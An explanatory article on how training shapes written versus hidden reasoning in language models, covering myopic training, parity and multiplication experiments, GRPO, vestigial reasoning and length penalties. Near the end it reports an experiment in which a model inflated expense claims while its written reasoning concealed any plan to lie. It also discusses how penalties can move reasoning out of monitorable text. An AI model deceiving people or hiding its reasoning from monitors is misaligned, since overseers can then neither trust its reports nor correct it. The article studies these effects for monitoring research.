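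To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from the loss at each position to the hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use those hidden states, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens.

They began with an artificial task that rewards preparation. At every position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the right output is x. When it is on, the right output at position n is

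sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

The easy method is to compute sin(10x) in the first layer as each number arrives, then add up ten stored results in the second. The current sine never affects the current output, so only later losses can reward the model for computing it. The table gives the error of the trained models, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26:

| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
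|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. Ordinary training taught the model to compute each sine in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which leaves a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it. A linear readout could recover the current position's sine after the first layer but those of the ten earlier positions only after the second, as the easy method requires.

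The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from random weights on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Preparing for later words also did very little harm to the ordinary model's next-word predictions. A second network that read the ordinary model's stored hidden states, but did not need to compute anything for later words, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

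In a further experiment with Pythia, a family of open models, the gap widened with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models plan for later words in a way small ones can't. But they started from models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Larger models may have learned to prepare more for later words, and so had more to lose in the switch to myopic training, which could explain part of the trend. All these models are also much smaller than current systems, so the small gap for GPT-2 is weak evidence about those systems.

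In the multiplication tests, myopic models seemed unable to use filler tokens, such as a row of dots. One would expect this, because the dots are easy to predict. Only the loss on the later answer can teach a model to do useful work at those positions.

Pretraining can therefore improve reasoning in hidden states through pre-caching, though pre-caching doesn't raise the limit on serial steps. Much of what a model prepares in ordinary text may also be unrelated to reasoning. For example, a hidden state that records the topic or the grammatical subject also helps the model predict later words.

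### The helpful token that nobody wrote

In a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu debated what pretraining fails to teach. Habryka argued that it doesn't train a model to write an unlikely token just because that token would make later ones easier to predict. If a problem statement is about to leave the model's context window, repeating it would help, but people seldom need to do this, so a model that imitates them won't learn to do it. In a comment, he gave the example of adding two numbers too long to add in one forward pass. The model could get all the digits right if it first wrote a token solely to gain more serial depth, but nothing in pretraining encourages this.

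He expected a little reinforcement learning to change that. He thought a few hundred to a thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to repeat the problem, and dxu agreed.

dxu was more optimistic about what imitation can teach. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, trained its network on searches that stopped after 800 positions, yet the network also improves much larger searches. By analogy, a model that has learned to continue human reasoning over a few thousand tokens may have learned something that also works over longer stretches. Habryka accepted the logic but disputed the premise that models learn to reason over thousands of tokens. He thought pretraining teaches "1-token reasoning", because each prediction starts from the correct earlier text and not from the model's own output.

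Another commenter pointed out that multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Sampling from the model therefore produces texts in the proportions it has learned, including texts that take an unlikely but helpful step. If 5% of authors show their working, a well-trained model will show it about 5% of the time. The claim still holds in a narrower form, since the model won't show its working more often than that just because doing so helps.

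A possible remedy is to optimise several tokens jointly, but the score for the whole sequence has to come from outside the model. One commenter asked an older OpenAI model for the probabilities of two continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a". A sensible 32-token opening had a log-probability of −35.3, while the letter "a" repeated 32 times had −23.5, so the model rated the repeated letter more than 100,000 times as likely. Training a model towards its own most probable long outputs would favour gibberish. Habryka replied that he meant to compare the outputs with real text. That would rule out the gibberish, but the model would again be learning to imitate people.

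### Why copied steps work

Pretraining directly trains the model to predict the reasoning steps that people wrote out, so it doesn't have to reward the choice to write them. An intermediate result that stays in the hidden states has no such target in ordinary text, so it gets credit only through its effect on the model's predictions of later words.

Training on text that never works through a whole problem can still prepare a model to do so in writing. In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman explain this with the "reasoning gap", the difference in accuracy between estimating something directly and estimating it through intermediate steps. They assume that training data are local, meaning each text mentions only a few closely related things.

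For example, take three yes-or-no facts, A, B and C. B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C agrees with B 90% of the time. Some texts mention A and B, others mention B and C, but none mentions A and C together. If A is true, the correct probability that C is true is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that must predict C directly from A has never seen how the two relate, and may fall back on how often C is true overall, say 50%. A model that first writes a guess for B and then predicts C from it uses two relationships it learned in training, and C comes out true 82% of the time. Prystawski, Li and Goodman proved that such a gap exists for an idealised learner on chains like this one. When they trained transformers on larger networks of related variables, intermediate steps helped only if the training data were local in this sense.

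Encyclopedias are similarly local, with separate articles on people and elements. The result explains why written chaining can work on facts a model has never seen together, though it doesn't prove that a transformer can't compute B silently. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues with invented people and cities, written chaining usually worked on such facts, while silent chaining failed. After pretraining, written chaining often starts with an advantage that is unrelated to the capacity of the weights.

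### Long traces that are easy to predict

Pretraining scores each token separately, so it suits some written methods better than others. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* compares methods for finding the shortest path through a network with up to seven layers of nodes. Each written step gives a partial path and its length. The efficient trace goes through the network layer by layer and averages 33 steps. A depth-first trace follows one route as far as it can, backtracks when it finds a shorter one, and averages 58 steps.

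Both methods had the same budget of 128 million training tokens. Because depth-first traces were longer, the model trained on them saw about a third fewer networks than the model trained on efficient traces, yet it found the best path more often on new networks. Writing every step of the efficient trace twice made accuracy slightly worse. A method that explored in random order did worst of all, although its traces were also longer than the efficient ones.

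Their explanation is that each depth-first step usually extends the one just before it, which makes the next token easier to predict. The models' confidence in their next token was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for random ones, which fits this explanation. On this evidence, a next-token predictor learns most easily from many small, predictable steps.

The study is less informative about reasoning without written tokens. A model trained on about 340,000 networks without any reasoning traces couldn't solve large new networks, but it had only three layers, so it may have been too shallow.

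The study also found that a model can write more steps than it needs. The researchers trained a model on traces that averaged 65 steps, including some repeated at random. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it wrote 231 steps and found the best path only 18% of the time. The extra steps came from getting stuck in loops rather than from more reasoning. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, the model wrote 74 steps and found the best path 81% of the time.

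### What a reward can reach

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so its choice of tokens affects the result. The basic method is the policy gradient. For a question x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the update follows the average over sampled responses of

A × [∇ log P(y₁ | x) + ∇ log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where ∇ marks the gradient with respect to the weights, and A is the response's reward minus the average reward. The same A multiplies every term. If "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon" earns more than the average, the written "86" gets the same credit as "radon", and so do the full stops.

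The update also changes the computation in the hidden states, because the probability of each token depends on the weights in every layer and, through attention, on hidden states at earlier positions. When a model answers "radon" immediately and gets it right, the update strengthens whatever internal computation led to that answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve both hidden and written reasoning at once, and it also changes how often the model uses each.

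A simple calculation shows which way it pushes. Let q be the probability that the model writes out its steps, R_w its accuracy when it does, and R_s its accuracy when it answers at once. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is qR_w + (1 − q)R_s. If the model sets q through a single internal score, the log of the odds of writing, then the gradient on that score is

q × (1 − q) × (R_w − R_s)

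Suppose a pretrained model writes out its steps 5% of the time, and answers correctly 95% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The gradient is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.026, so training makes the model more likely to write its steps. This effect is weak while written steps are rare, because the model produces few examples to reward. It disappears if the model becomes equally accurate without writing its steps, and reverses if it becomes more accurate without them.

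This formula does not include the model's capacity. Extra capacity could favour reasoning inside the weights only indirectly, by making answers given without written reasoning more accurate or quicker to improve.

### A contest between short answers and long workings

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) compares written and internal reasoning almost directly. Its main task is computing the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences show the running parity after every bit, which takes 50 tokens, and the rest give only the answer. The architecture can compute parity either way, but doing it internally is extremely hard to learn without intermediate results.

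Pretraining taught the model to use the two formats in the right proportions. It wrote a long response about 25% of the time and got it right, and otherwise it guessed, which gave an overall accuracy of

25% × 1 + 75% × 0.5 = 62.5%

However, under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, accuracy stayed at chance even after nearly 13 million sequences. The failure occurs at the second token. A long response begins with the value of the first bit, and a short response matches that value half the time by chance. Once the model has written that value, it has a 60% probability of stopping and a 40% probability of continuing, so under greedy decoding it stops after one token. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when long sequences make up more than a third of the data, which is also roughly where the real transformers began to succeed.

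Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost immediately, and response length rose from 1 token to 50. The model had learned the long method during pretraining but rarely used it.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in STaR, one of the three algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested. It samples responses, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. If p is the current share of long responses, the next share is 2p/(1 + p). Starting from different shares, this gives:

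| Rounds | Start at 25% | Start at 5% | Start at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 57% | 17% | 4% |
| 4 | 84% | 46% | 14% |
| 6 | 96% | 77% | 39% |

The greedy model switches to long responses once their share exceeds a third. This takes one round if the share starts at 25%, four if it starts at 5% and six if it starts at 1%. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that pretraining followed by STaR learns parity efficiently, provided long workings aren't exponentially rare in the data. Their proof uses a reward that checks the whole working as well as the answer.

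These results count against PREFERENCE as a general rule. The network had the capacity to answer without writing out its reasoning, and writing earned no bonus, yet it learned to write its reasoning out. Tsilivis and colleagues stress that the longer responses helped by making the task learnable from a practical number of examples, not by making up for a lack of depth.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the model never did better than guessing when it answered without writing out its reasoning. With only 11 or 12 bits, pretraining alone sometimes taught the model to answer correctly with a single token, though it took a long time. But 12 bits allow only 4,096 inputs, and 100,000 batches of 256 would show each one about 6,000 times. The model could have memorised them all, so this isn't clear evidence that it learned to compute parity silently. The result does show that training doesn't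 always favour written reasoning once silent answers become accurate.

If reinforcement learning started too early, before the model had properly learned the long method, responses could get longer without becoming correct. When only 5% of the data contained long workings, reinforcement learning didn't succeed reliably after 20,000 steps of pretraining, but it succeeded more often after 50,000.

### Multiplication and school maths

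Parity is an unusual test case because it needs so little depth. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on multiplication, where a method without written working is harder for the model to represent. They trained GPT-2 from random weights on five-digit problems, with written working in a quarter of the examples. Accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero during pretraining, then rose quickly during reinforcement learning as the responses grew longer. On seven-digit problems with written working in only a tenth of the examples, no run learned the written method in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had no such method to strengthen.

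They also fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems from GSM8K, keeping the written solution in only 5% of the examples. At first it mostly answered with little or no working. After about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, nearly all its responses to a sample question contained a full solution. It soon matched a model trained on written solutions for every problem, then kept improving, with responses longer and wordier than anything in the fine-tuning data. By then it was probably drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

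In one variation that fits this pattern less well, the fine-tuning data contained no written solutions, yet reinforcement learning still succeeded from two of the starting points without responses getting longer. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the success to pretraining data. The model may have become better at answering without written reasoning, or at using the few words it already wrote. Accuracy and response length alone can't distinguish these explanations.

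### Credit for words that did no work

A sample from the GSM8K experiment shows how crude the reward is. Early in training, the model made 32 attempts at a question about a girl's age. The section meant for reasoning often contained filler, such as a timestamp. The only attempt that got the full reward for the correct answer, 13, had "could not solve the problem" in its reasoning section.

The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the mean reward for the question from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. On the rewards listed, the lucky attempt gets an advantage of more than 5, while a typical wrong attempt gets about −0.15. The update therefore makes the model considerably more likely to write "could not solve the problem" when given this question again.

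Such accidents average out over many questions, because a phrase unrelated to success also appears in failures. The average push on that phrase is zero, so training does not systematically add or remove it.

The same holds for steps that used to be useful. Suppose a model learns to solve a type of problem by writing out steps, and the updates improve its silent computation until it can answer without them. The formula for the choice between routes then gives a gradient of zero, and the model may keep writing steps that no longer affect its answers. Some AI safety researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

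Two informal experiments fit this account. In one, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as favouring applicants of one nationality. After training, it made mostly the same decisions when it had to answer without writing anything first. In the other, training rewarded a model that filed expense claims for larger payouts and penalised it for writing out plans to lie. The model learned to inflate the amounts while its written reasoning showed no plan to lie, and deleting that reasoning didn't change its behaviour.

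The expense experiment also shows a pressure towards reasoning in the hidden states that is unrelated to ease of learning. Penalising what a model writes reduces the reward for written planning, but the same plan in the hidden states incurs no penalty. If the task is simple enough for one forward pass, the model can stop writing the plan and still use it to answer.

Vestigial steps make it harder to measure a preference for written reasoning by the length of a model's output, because a model that writes fifty steps may be using all, some or none of them. Vestigial steps could also explain the earlier finding that some trained models kept their performance without their reasoning tokens.

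### When tokens cost something

Written steps are free under a reward that checks only the answer. If longer responses lose some of their reward, the push towards writing becomes

q × (1 − q) × (R_w − R_s − extra cost of writing)

When training penalises written tokens, it favours answering without written reasoning whenever the gain in accuracy from writing it out is smaller than the penalty. If the model can already solve a problem both ways, even a tiny penalty is enough to favour leaving the reasoning out.

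Tsilivis and colleagues tested a length penalty on a model trained to compute the parity of 15 bits. The pretraining data included full workings, shorter workings that skipped every other step, and bare answers. The model learned the full working early in pretraining and the shorter one much later. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint produced almost only full workings. From a late checkpoint it produced a mixture of full and shorter workings, as one would expect if training favours neither of two methods that are always right.

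The penalty took away 0.4 × (length ÷ 15) from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Ignoring the token that ends the response, the average rewards are approximately:

| Response | Tokens | Average reward if the model executes it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full working | 15 | 0.60 |
| Shorter working | 8 | 0.79 |
| One-token guess | 1 | 0.47 |

Training with the penalty from the late checkpoint produced an accurate model that used fewer tokens, but training from the early checkpoint failed. The reward itself didn't favour guessing, since by these figures a reliable full working still earned more reward than a guess. The penalty seems to have disrupted learning before the model could use a better method consistently.

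This is only one small experiment, and the model wrote less but did not stop writing. Still, it suggests that a penalty on tokens works best when the model has already learned to do without some of them. The shortest-path study proposes, as future work, that penalising long output or gradually shortening the training traces might lead a model to internalise a more efficient method. Existing training schedules that delete steps work in a similar way, except that researchers choose in advance which steps to delete.

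The training algorithm can affect response length even when the reward doesn't depend on it. The version of GRPO that Tsilivis and colleagues describe divides each response's total loss by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong 50-token response therefore gets a fiftieth of the penalty that a one-token wrong answer gets. Credit for correct responses is divided in the same way, so the overall effect on length depends on how often long and short responses are right.

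People who want to monitor written reasoning disagree about length penalties. A penalty would probably remove vestigial steps, so more of the remaining text would affect the answer. But it would also reward a model for packing more into each word, which could make the text harder to read, or for moving steps into the forward pass, where they leave no text. Without a penalty, a model has more words that could hide information, but training puts less pressure on it to use them efficiently.
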